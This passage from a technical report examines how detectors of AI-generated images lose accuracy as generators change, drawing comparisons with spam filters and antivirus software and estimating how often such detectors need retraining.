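Dalvi and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary concept drift, where the data change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. To imitate ordinary drift, they trained filters on the linguistics collection and ran them on a different one, whose legitimate mail was about conferences and jobs. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection.

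### Which parts of the game apply to images

Some people deliberately alter AI-generated pictures to get them past detectors, much as spammers alter messages to get them past filters. A company that makes an image generator, by contrast, competes on the quality, speed and price of its pictures. It gains little when a detector misses one, so it would not pay for a change that served only to evade detection.

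GANs are a partial exception, since a GAN is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. But that network is part of the training program, and the GAN's makers do not need to know which detectors other people use.

Companies therefore do not usually change their image generators in response to a detector update. The update stays useful until a company changes its generator for some other reason, whereas an effective spam rule can stop working because spammers change their messages to evade it.

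Generator updates can weaken detectors even when nobody intends them to. Ordinary drift hardly affected the spam filters in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 cut the detection rates of five image detectors by 42 to 51 points. One likely reason is that a spammer still has to make an offer that people can read and act on, so some of the evidence stays in the message. A generator's statistical trace, by contrast, serves no purpose for the company or its customers, so a new decoder can remove it by accident without users noticing.

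The table compares the three fields on this and other points.

| | Malware | Spam | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it changes | Partly to escape detection | Partly to escape filters, partly because products change | Mostly for better, faster or cheaper pictures |
| Sources | Very many new files, in fewer families | Many senders, some with the same mailing software | A limited set of widely used generators, plus thousands of variants |
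| What a change must preserve | The harmful function | A readable offer and a way to respond | The look of the picture, but not the trace |
| Feedback from detectors | Authors can scan a file before releasing it | Senders can run a free filter on a message | Available, but generator makers have little use for it |
| Old tools | Some old families keep spreading | Old and new tricks coexist | Old generators still work, and old fakes keep circulating |
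| Labelled samples | Slow, because verdicts take time to settle | Trap addresses and user reports | Easy to make with a public generator, hard to get for pictures found online |
| Harm from a false alarm | A blocked program | A lost message | A real picture dismissed as fake, or a person wrongly accused |

The difference in motive is a matter of degree. Fawcett writes that spammers have "a strong interest" in making spam indistinguishable from legitimate mail, but much spam changed only because the products it advertised changed. Malware authors often alter their files, but Sophos found little sign that they were trying to evade machine learning in particular.

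### Better pictures are not always harder to detect

If companies change their generators mainly to improve the pictures, one might expect each improvement to make detection harder. The evidence for this is weak. Gushchin and colleagues assembled the hardest part of their *REALIS* collection in steps and recorded the average AUC of ready-made detectors along the way:

- They kept only pictures of a kind about equally common among photographs and fakes, judging by content and image quality. The average AUC fell from 0.826 to 0.809.
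- They kept only the hardest generators, and it fell to 0.723.
- They kept only pictures that a vision-language model rated at least 8 for quality on every scale, and it fell to 0.716.

So the choice of generator mattered much more than the quality of the individual picture. But the last step could make only a limited difference, because Gushchin and colleagues had already removed failed pictures.

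*Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports a similar result for video. Detectors' results were correlated with aesthetic quality, but in further tests, detectors trained on high-quality generators often did better as some measures of video quality improved, which contradicts the idea that better videos are harder to detect.

A generator can therefore fool people and still leave a clear trace, while one that makes less convincing images can escape a detector because its trace is unfamiliar. A new generator design is more likely to cause a detector to fail than an improvement in realism is.

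### How many generators a detector has to cover

Antivirus companies deal with millions of new files a month. Tests of image detectors usually cover a few dozen generators, but many more exist. Gushchin and colleagues mention a collection, Community Forensics, with pictures from 4,803 models.

Many such models are modified versions of a few popular ones, and a detector may not need separate training for each. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) tested two commercial detectors, Hive and Optic, on pictures from five sources, including Stable Diffusion XL and a group of modified versions of it from the model-sharing site Civitai. Both detectors caught every picture from these two sources.

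The same detectors did worst on Adobe's Firefly, which was then fairly new. Hive misclassified 6 of 70 Firefly pictures as human art and gave uncertain results for 3, while Optic misclassified 2 and gave uncertain results for 2. The study suggests the companies had fewer training samples from Firefly. The numbers are small but consistent with the idea that a new line of generators matters more than another variant of an old one.

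According to Gushchin and colleagues, Community Forensics found that detectors got better at detecting images from unfamiliar generators as the number and diversity of generators in their training data increased.

Detectors also have to recognize images from old generators, because people can keep using a downloaded model for years, just as some spammers kept using old mailing software.

### Labels and false alarms

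People can usually recognise spam, so their reports give filter makers a steady supply of labelled samples. User reports are less reliable for pictures. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people distinguished AI-generated pictures from real ones with only about 62% accuracy. A detector trained on such reports would learn many of the users' mistakes.

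False alarms do harm in all three fields, but how much depends on what happens to a flagged item. Fawcett quotes Ken Schneider of the filtering company BrightMail, who argues that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of a filter, because users then have to search their spam folders. But avoiding false alarms means missing more spam. In an experiment, Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for a false alarm from 10 to 1,000 times that for a missed spam message. Their ordinary filter's false alarms fell from two to one, but the spam messages it missed rose from 94 to 165.

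With images, a false alarm can discredit a real photograph of a crime or lead to an accusation against an artist. As with malware, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how common fakes are. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of the essays are AI-written, only about 16% of its flags are right, but if half are, 95% of its flags are right.

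A news agency and a forum for AI art could therefore need different thresholds for the same detector. Image processing makes a threshold harder to choose. Gushchin and colleagues found that detectors did worse on processed images largely because they flagged more real ones as AI-generated.

### The limit as fakes approach real photographs

Retraining can help only if fakes still differ from photographs in some way. Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit on what any detector can achieve in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). Their proof holds for any two distributions, so it applies to photographs and AI-generated pictures as well as to text.

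The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV. If P(x) is the probability that a photograph is the picture x, and Q(x) is the probability that a generated picture is x, then

TV = 1/2 × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all possible pictures

TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no picture could come from both. The following invented example sorts pictures into three kinds.

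| Trace in the picture | Photographs | AI-generated pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Weak | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
| Strong | 5% | 40% | 35 points |

Half the sum of the differences is 50 points, so TV is 0.5. A detector that flags both weak and strong traces has a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The gap between the two rates is 50 points, and no detector can make it larger, because

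detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + TV

Since AUC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate, one can calculate the largest possible AUC by taking the highest detection rate that this rule allows at every false alarm rate. The result is the bound that Sadasivan and colleagues proved:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.5, the bound is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.875. For a TV of 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595, little better than chance. Even the best detector can fall short of the bound. In the example with three kinds of picture, it reaches only about 0.77.

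The limit is stricter for users who cannot accept many false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 51% of fakes if TV is 0.5, and at most 11% if TV is 0.1. Catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

Aczel and colleagues prove that if generated pictures have exactly the same distribution as real ones, no detector can do better than always guessing the more common class. As long as any difference remains, some detector can do better than chance, although nobody may have built it yet.

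Schnell emphasises that this limit comes from the evidence in the item, not from the quality of the classifier. An old detector may therefore do badly on a new generator either because it misses a difference that is still there, which retraining could correct, or because there is little difference left to learn.

### How close generators are to the limit

Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models lower TV. They estimated TV for several sizes of the language model GPT-2 and found that larger versions came closer to human text. They also point out that estimating the true TV from a finite set of samples is extremely hard.

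For images, one can turn the bound around and calculate the smallest TV that is compatible with a measured AUC:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUC))

The detector FOX had an AUC of 0.993 on Seedream 5.0, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.88 between that generator's pictures and the photographs in the test. Part of that distance may come from differences in subject or file format rather than traces left by the generator. FOX's AUC of 0.536 on FLUX.2 Klein does not show that FLUX.2 Klein's pictures are indistinguishable from photographs, because a detector trained on them might recognise them easily.

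Aczel and colleagues also found signs that generators can leave plenty of evidence in their images. They trained the same type of diffusion model on 19 collections of small pictures, then trained detectors for each collection. The strongest detector was almost perfect on most of them. Very simple collections were harder, because the generator could reproduce them almost exactly. Very varied ones were also harder for the smaller detectors, which could not tell the generator's errors from natural variety.

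On medical scans, detection became easier as image width rose from 32 to 128 pixels. Larger images give a generator more detail to get right. However, the experiment used small generators built for the purpose, and each detector was tested on images from the same generator it had trained on, so the results do not show how close the best commercial models are to the limit.

Compression can bring the limit closer even if the generator does not improve. If a platform processes photographs and fakes in the same way, the processing may reduce the total variation distance (TV) between them but cannot increase it.

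### Many pictures from one source

The bound applies to a decision about a single item. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) argues in response that an investigator often has more than one. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot, for instance, can collect many of its posts, and the evidence accumulates even if each post provides very little.

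Suppose that a trace appears in 55% of a generator's pictures and in 45% of photographs, so that TV is 0.1. An investigator counts how many pictures from one account have the trace, knowing that either all of them are generated or none are. The AUC for deciding which is true rises with the number of pictures:

| Pictures from the account | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
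| 400 | 0.998 |

Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV². If TV fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the investigator would need about 400 pictures instead of 100 to reach an AUC of 0.92.

*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies this reasoning to images and concludes that it is always possible to tell real images from generated ones. This is true only if some difference remains and the investigator has enough pictures, which must be independent and come from one source. A set of pictures from an account that mixes its owner's photographs with AI-generated images does not come from one source, and 100 copies of one picture are not 100 independent samples. The method can help a platform investigate suspicious accounts, but it does not help a journalist with a single photograph from a stranger.

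### Why perfect virus detection is impossible

Malware detection has a theoretical limit too, but of a different kind. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that spreads by inserting copies of itself, sometimes altered ones, into other programs. In an earlier text, *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), he proved that no program can correctly identify every virus without ever making a mistake. The proof works by contradiction:

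1. Suppose that a program D can examine any program and always say correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Someone writes a new program that first runs D on itself.
3. If D's answer is "virus", the new program infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D was wrong.
4. If D's answer is "not a virus", the new program infects other files, so it is a virus and D was wrong again.

D therefore cannot exist. In a review of such results, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list other malware problems that no program can always solve, such as detecting whether a program unpacks hidden code or acts only on a particular trigger.

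Cohen's proof rules out a detector that is always right, but not one that is right 99.9% of the time. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others. He also pointed out that any particular virus has a detector that can catch it, though every detector misses some virus. The total variation bound limits the error rates themselves, so it can rule out even a moderately good detector.

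A virus also has to keep doing something harmful. Cohen described one that inserts random statements between the ones it needs each time it copies itself. Its bytes change, but it still infects other files, which a behaviour blocker may detect.

A picture has no behaviour of this kind. A fake photograph of a flood and a real one both just appear on the screen. If a generator left no trace, the remaining evidence would be outside the file, for example in weather records or in other photographs of the same street.

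### Sample images, watermarks and provenance records

Companies that make image generators can help detector makers in ways that malware authors never would. The simplest is to provide sample images, which they could do before a generator is released. An antivirus company has to wait until somebody finds a new virus, but a detector's makers can produce labelled images themselves as soon as they have access to a new generator. Private and modified models are harder to cover because their owners may not give anyone access.

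A company can also add a watermark, a pattern in the picture that people do not notice but a program can read. Sadasivan and colleagues note that a watermark can bring the bound close to 1, because it creates a deliberate difference between generated and human-made material. The watermark can also stay the same when the generator changes, so if a company gives its generator a new decoder but keeps the watermark, the same program can still recognise the pictures.

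A provenance record is a digitally signed note attached to an image file that describes how the picture was made and edited. Many companies use the C2PA standard for these records. Unlike a detector's score, a valid record can identify the program that made the picture. But the record is separate from the pixels, so a screenshot or a copy saved without the record lacks this information.

Adoption grew in 2026, partly because of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), companies that offer generative AI systems in the EU have had to mark their output in a machine-readable form since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that companies that break this rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,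 whichever is higher.

One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code, which calls for several layers of marking, including signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, the maker of FLUX. Google, which has its own watermark called SynthID, is also working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI, according to Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026).

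The number of signatories does not measure how many of the pictures in circulation are marked. Companies do not have to mark pictures available before 2 August 2026, so most older fakes will remain unmarked. People who run an open-source generator on their own computer may also be able to leave out the marking, and 33 of the 42 generators in *REALIS* are open source.

Watermarks can also be misleading. In experiments on text, Sadasivan and colleagues both removed and imitated a watermark, so neither its presence nor its absence proved where a text came from. Gushchin and colleagues warn that adding a watermark to an image can create new patterns that cause false alarms in ordinary detectors. A photographer who watermarks real pictures to protect them could therefore make them look generated to a detector.

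Reading the marks is also difficult. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) argues that a company can fully comply with the EU rule while a person who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. A platform could check for marks automatically and show users the result. It would still need a detector for unmarked pictures, trained on images from generators that leave no mark.

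## How often to retrain an image detector

The makers of a detector for unmarked pictures have to decide when to retrain it. A first estimate needs two numbers: the percentage points of detection the detector loses each month (r) and the loss its makers can accept before an update (L). Then

interval between updates = L / r

In the CONVEX test on pictures from X, RINE's detection rate fell by about 35 points between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2025. The midpoints of those periods are 30 months apart, so RINE lost about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, it would lose 5 points in a little over four months. The table applies the same calculation to two other models in that test and to Adaware, the antivirus product whose detection rate fell from 73.2% to 51.5% in about five days without updates.

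| Detector | Rate of loss | Interval for a 2-point loss | 5-point loss | 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 1.18 points a month | 1.7 months | 4.2 months | 8.5 months |
| B-Free | 0.96 points a month | 2.1 months | 5.2 months | 10.4 months |
| Gemma 3 | 0.66 points a month | 3.0 months | 7.5 months | 15.1 months |
| Adaware | 4.34 points a day | 0.5 days | 1.2 days | 2.3 days |

The acceptable loss is a choice that depends on how much harm a missed fake would do. The retraining interval also depends on which measure the makers use. RINE's overall accuracy fell by only 20 points, because its false alarm rate rose much less than its detection rate fell. At that rate, a 5-point loss of accuracy would take about seven and a half months.

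### What the calculation assumes

The formula leaves out the time needed to collect pictures, train and test. If this takes d months, each version's training data are already d months old when it enters service, and the interval shrinks to L/r − d. With one month of preparation, RINE's interval falls from 4.2 to 3.2 months.

It also assumes that each update restores full accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy on the generators learned so far slipped from 99.1% to 92.3% over 13 updates. Suppose that an update recovers only a share c of the loss and the rest carries over to the next period. After several updates, the loss just before each one settles at a value x, where

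x = (1 − c)x + rT

and T is the interval. This gives x = rT/c, so keeping x at L requires an interval of cL/r. If updates recover 80% of the loss, RINE's interval is 3.4 months instead of 4.2. If part of the loss is permanent because new fakes leave less evidence, it keeps adding up and no interval can hold the total at 5 points.

The most doubtful assumption is that a picture's date can be used as a measure of the detector's age. RINE was trained on ProGAN, a generator from October 2017, so the test covers its decline between roughly the sixth and eighth years after that generator. A freshly retrained detector might decline faster because it starts with higher accuracy, or more slowly if training on many recent generators prepares it for their successors. Four or five months is therefore only a rough estimate, but image detectors seem to need updates every few months rather than every day,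 as antivirus programs do.

### Losses that come in steps

A monthly average also hides how the loss arrives. The loss from one new generator is roughly

share of AI-generated pictures that come from it × drop in detection rate on those pictures

In Thakur, Li and Stamp's test, detection rates on Stable Diffusion 3.5 were 42 to 51 percentage points lower than on familiar generators. A generator like that would lower a platform's overall detection rate by the full 5-point allowance if it made 10% to 12% of the AI pictures there, and by about one point if it made 2%.

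How fast that share grows depends partly on how people get the new version. Someone who runs a downloaded model can keep it for years, but an online service can move most of its users to a new one at once. When Midjourney replaced V7 with V8.1 as its default model, it announced that it would retire the V8.0 test version two weeks later. Google (2026) told developers to move from Nano Banana 2 to Nano Banana 2.1, although it set no shutdown date for the older model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products, so a new default model there can quickly change the mix of images a detector receives.

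The date a generator becomes widely available can matter more than the date of its first release. Chrysidis and colleagues link one rise in the number of notes on AI-generated images to what they call the public release of DALL-E 3 in August 2024, but Pellegrini and colleagues date that generator to September 2023. Many more people probably gained access to it in 2024. If so, a detector's makers had almost a year to prepare.

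A retraining schedule based on average decline can leave a sudden drop uncorrected for months. In a hypothetical case, a detector loses 15 points at the end of June, when a popular service switches to a new generator, and loses nothing else all year. Its average decline is 1.25 points a month, so if the acceptable loss is 5 points, it would be updated every four months. With updates at the end of April, August and December, the detector runs for two months with three times the acceptable loss, and the April and December updates have no loss to correct. A single update in mid-July would have ended the loss after two weeks.

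As with antivirus updates, a generator released at a random time stays out of the training data for half the retraining interval on average, plus any preparation time.

### Major releases from January 2025 to November 2026

OpenAI, Google and Midjourney alone released at least 15 image generators or new versions in this period.

| Date | Generator | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o's image generator | OpenAI |
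| April 2025 | Midjourney V7 | Midjourney |
| May 2025 | Imagen 4 | Google |
| August 2025 | Imagen 4 Fast | Google |
| August 2025 | Nano Banana | Google |
| November 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | Google |
| December 2025 | GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI |
| 26 February 2026 | Nano Banana 2 | Google |
| 17 March 2026 | Midjourney V8 (test version) | Midjourney |
| 21 April 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.0 | OpenAI |
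| 30 April 2026 | Midjourney V8.1 | Midjourney |
| 30 June 2026 | Nano Banana 2 Lite | Google |
| 8 September 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | OpenAI |
| After 22 September 2026 | Nano Banana 2.1 | Google |
| 4 November 2026 | Images 2.6 | OpenAI |

Most of these dates come from the companies. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), and the announcement of Images 2.6 give the dates of OpenAI's 2026 releases. Google's *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026) dates that generator and its two predecessors. *Announcing Imagen 4 Fast and the general availability of the Imagen 4* (Fortin and Odoom, 2025) covers the August version of Imagen, and Google's developer release notes (2026) date Nano Banana 2 Lite. Midjourney gives the date for V8.1.

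The evidence for the other dates is less direct. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* dates OpenAI's two earlier generators, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Midjourney V8.1 Explained* dates V7, and Blake Crosley's *Midjourney V8 Prompting* (2026) dates the first V8. Google's release notes, which run from newest to oldest, list Nano Banana 2.1 above the entry for 22 September.

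Fifteen releases in 23 months is about one every seven weeks, so a four-month interval would usually contain two or three. Without the faster or lighter variants and the decimal-numbered updates, the count is eight, or about one every three months. Both counts are minimums because they leave out generators that other companies released in this period, including FLUX.2 Klein and Seedream 5.0.

The releases were also unevenly spaced, so retraining on a fixed schedule would not match them closely. Four came within nine weeks in the spring of 2026, but about three months passed between Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro.

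Many of these releases probably did not require retraining. For each of four successive Midjourney versions, Epstein and colleagues' detector distinguished the new pictures from real ones almost perfectly before it had trained on that version. Version numbers are a poor guide to which releases require retraining. Descriptions of improvements don't help either. OpenAI says Images 2.5 has more natural lighting and richer textures than its predecessor, but this does not show whether the statistical trace changed, which can only be determined by testing the detector on the new pictures.

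In Wang and colleagues' collection, 13 of the 26 generators that followed ProGAN led to an update. If half of the 15 releases above had also led to updates, a detector would have needed seven or eight in 23 months, or about one every three months. This is close to the interval calculated from RINE's decline, but the agreement may be accidental. Wang and colleagues' collection included older research models, and file format may have caused two of the updates.

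### Retraining by calendar, by release or by trigger

A detector's makers can retrain it on fixed dates, after every release of a widely used generator, or when a measured condition is met. None of the experiments on image detectors described so far compared these three schedules directly. The table gives estimates of how each would have worked from January 2025 to November 2026.

| Schedule | Updates in 23 months | Time before an update covers a new generator | What it needs | What it can miss |
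|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every four months | 5 | Two months on average, plus preparation | Recent pictures of both kinds | A sudden loss just after an update |
| After each major release | 15 | Preparation only | Access to the new generator | Private models, changes in photographs or compression |
| When accuracy falls below a limit | 7 or 8, if half of the releases cause a fall | Preparation, plus the time until the fall is measurable | Fresh pictures with reliable labels | Generators that make few of the pictures |

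#### By calendar

A fixed schedule is easy to plan and picks up gradual changes that no company announces, such as new phone cameras or heavier compression on a platform. But some updates achieve little. In Pantsios and colleagues' simulation of quarterly updates, the last two of four brought almost no gain.

Pellegrini and colleagues recommend retraining regularly on generators in order of their release, and Chrysidis and colleagues call for repeated retraining to keep pace with new generators. Neither group says how often. AI-GenBench, the benchmark from Pellegrini and colleagues, adds generators four at a time rather than on a fixed schedule. The first generators of successive groups came out between 2 and 21 months apart, averaging nine and a half months. A detector retrained every nine months would therefore have had hardly any new material to learn from in 2020 and would have fallen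 several generators behind in late 2021.

#### By release

Retraining after each new generator is released closes the gap fastest, at least for generators the public can access. Pellegrini and colleagues object that methods relying on a few samples from each new generator fail in the hardest cases, when no samples are available. They expect a detector trained on all known generators to recognise many new ones without samples from them, because related generators leave similar traces. If they are right, retraining after every release is often unnecessary.

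#### By trigger

A trigger such as Wang and colleagues' 90% rule avoids most unnecessary updates, but it needs labelled pictures from the platform, and Community Notes could supply some. Chrysidis and colleagues designed their program to process each new batch of notes, and the median AI-generated image received its first note 11.7 hours after someone posted it. Like CONVEX, such a sample would include some wrong labels and miss any fakes that fool everyone.

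The number of labelled pictures limits how small a loss the trigger can find. For a detection rate p measured on n AI-generated pictures, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

CONVEX contains 5,520 AI-generated images from 2025, an average of 460 a month. If a detector catches 75% of them, its monthly detection rate has a margin of error of 4 percentage points, and the difference between two months has a margin of 5.6. A real drop of 5 points from one month to the next could therefore be mistaken for chance variation. Waiting for more images makes the measurement more precise but delays the update.

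An overall detection rate can also hide a severe failure on one generator. If a new generator makes 5% of AI pictures and the detector's rate on them is 60 percentage points lower than on the rest, the overall rate falls by only 3 points. When the generator's share reaches 20%, the overall rate is down 12 points. Testing the detector separately on that generator's pictures would reveal the problem at the start.

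The retraining triggers that worked without labels for malware might also help with image detectors, but they could raise many false alarms because the subjects people post change with the news.

### Faulty updates

Every update can introduce new errors, and frequent updates leave less time to find them. *Instability and Modern Anti-Virus Software* (Seltzer, 2007) describes a case from that year in which an update made Kaspersky's antivirus program wrongly identify explorer.exe, which runs the Windows desktop, as infected with the Huhk-C virus. According to the account Seltzer cites, this affected only companies that scanned their networks during the hours when the update was available.

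The other case was a defective patch for Norton 360, which Seltzer used himself. The patch did not install completely, and his computer locked up whenever he tried to browse the web. Restarting made the program try to install the patch again. Symantec took several hours to fix the problem.

Seltzer thought antivirus companies had no good alternative to releasing some signatures without thorough testing, because testing every one would put their products too far behind new malware to be useful. Kaspersky sometimes issued updates every hour. Solomon, who had written a well-known early antivirus program, doubted that even weekly updates left enough time for proper tests.

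Makers of image detectors have more time to test updates than antivirus makers do. At the rates in the first table, RINE's detection rate would fall by about 0.3 points during a week of testing, while Adaware's would fall by 4.3 points in a single day. Makers of image detectors therefore have little reason to release an untested update.

One purpose of such a test is to catch forgetting. When Wang and colleagues updated a detector by training it only on each new generator, its average accuracy on all the generators it had learned fell from 74.3% to 51.9% with the Stable Diffusion 2.1 update, barely better than guessing. A version they retrained from scratch on all the material never fell below 95%. Testing the updated detector on a stored set of older fakes would have revealed the failure before anyone used the detector.

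Measuring the false alarm rate takes an even larger test. Suppose a platform checks a million pictures a day and 2% of them are AI-generated. An update that raises the detection rate by 5 points catches 1,000 more fakes a day. If it also raises the false alarm rate by 0.1 points, it wrongly flags 980 more real pictures a day. Measuring a false alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 points takes about 38,000 photographs. They should be recent, come from many cameras, and be processed the same way the platform processes its pictures.

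Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Pellegrini and colleagues trained their largest detector through all nine periods of AI-GenBench in 26 hours on a workstation with one graphics card. The last period, which covers all 36 generators, processes about a fifth of the training images, so it would take roughly five hours. A commercial detector may train on far more images, but collecting and checking them would probably still take longer than the training.

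### Combining the three schedules

The weaknesses of the three schedules differ enough that a combination should work better than any of them alone. One version would be:

1. Within days of a major release, make about 200 pictures with the new generator, process them as the platform would, and run the detector on them and on recent photographs.
2. If the detection rate has dropped but the AUC is still high, try a new threshold. If the AUC has dropped too, retrain on the new pictures together with a sample of older ones.
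3. Retrain as well when the detection rate on fresh labelled pictures from the platform has fallen by more than the acceptable loss.
4. If four months pass without an update, retrain on recent fakes and recent photographs anyway.

Testing after each release has the best support, because several experiments found that detectors can fail on one new generator while still working on others released at about the same time. A test of 200 pictures has a margin of error of at most 7 percentage points, small enough to detect a 40-point loss. The choice between adjusting the threshold and retraining is also based on measurements, mainly Yang and colleagues' tests of adjusted thresholds. Keeping a sample of older pictures reduced forgetting in most of the experiments that tried it.

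The limit that triggers retraining is a matter of judgement. Wang and colleagues tested 90% but did not compare it with 85% or 95%. RINE's detection rate on social media started near 75%, which is below a 90% limit from the first day, so it is more practical to set the limit relative to each detector's starting rate.

The four-month refresh is also a judgement, based on the decline of two detectors on one platform rather than a comparison of different intervals. The case for refreshing the photographs comes mainly from spam filters, not tests of image detectors.

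A detector's makers can adjust the refresh interval based on their own results. If two refreshes in a row don't improve the detector's performance on new pictures, they could wait six months before the next one. If the trigger keeps starting updates before the four months are over, the scheduled refresh rarely happens, so collecting labelled pictures faster would help more than shortening the interval.
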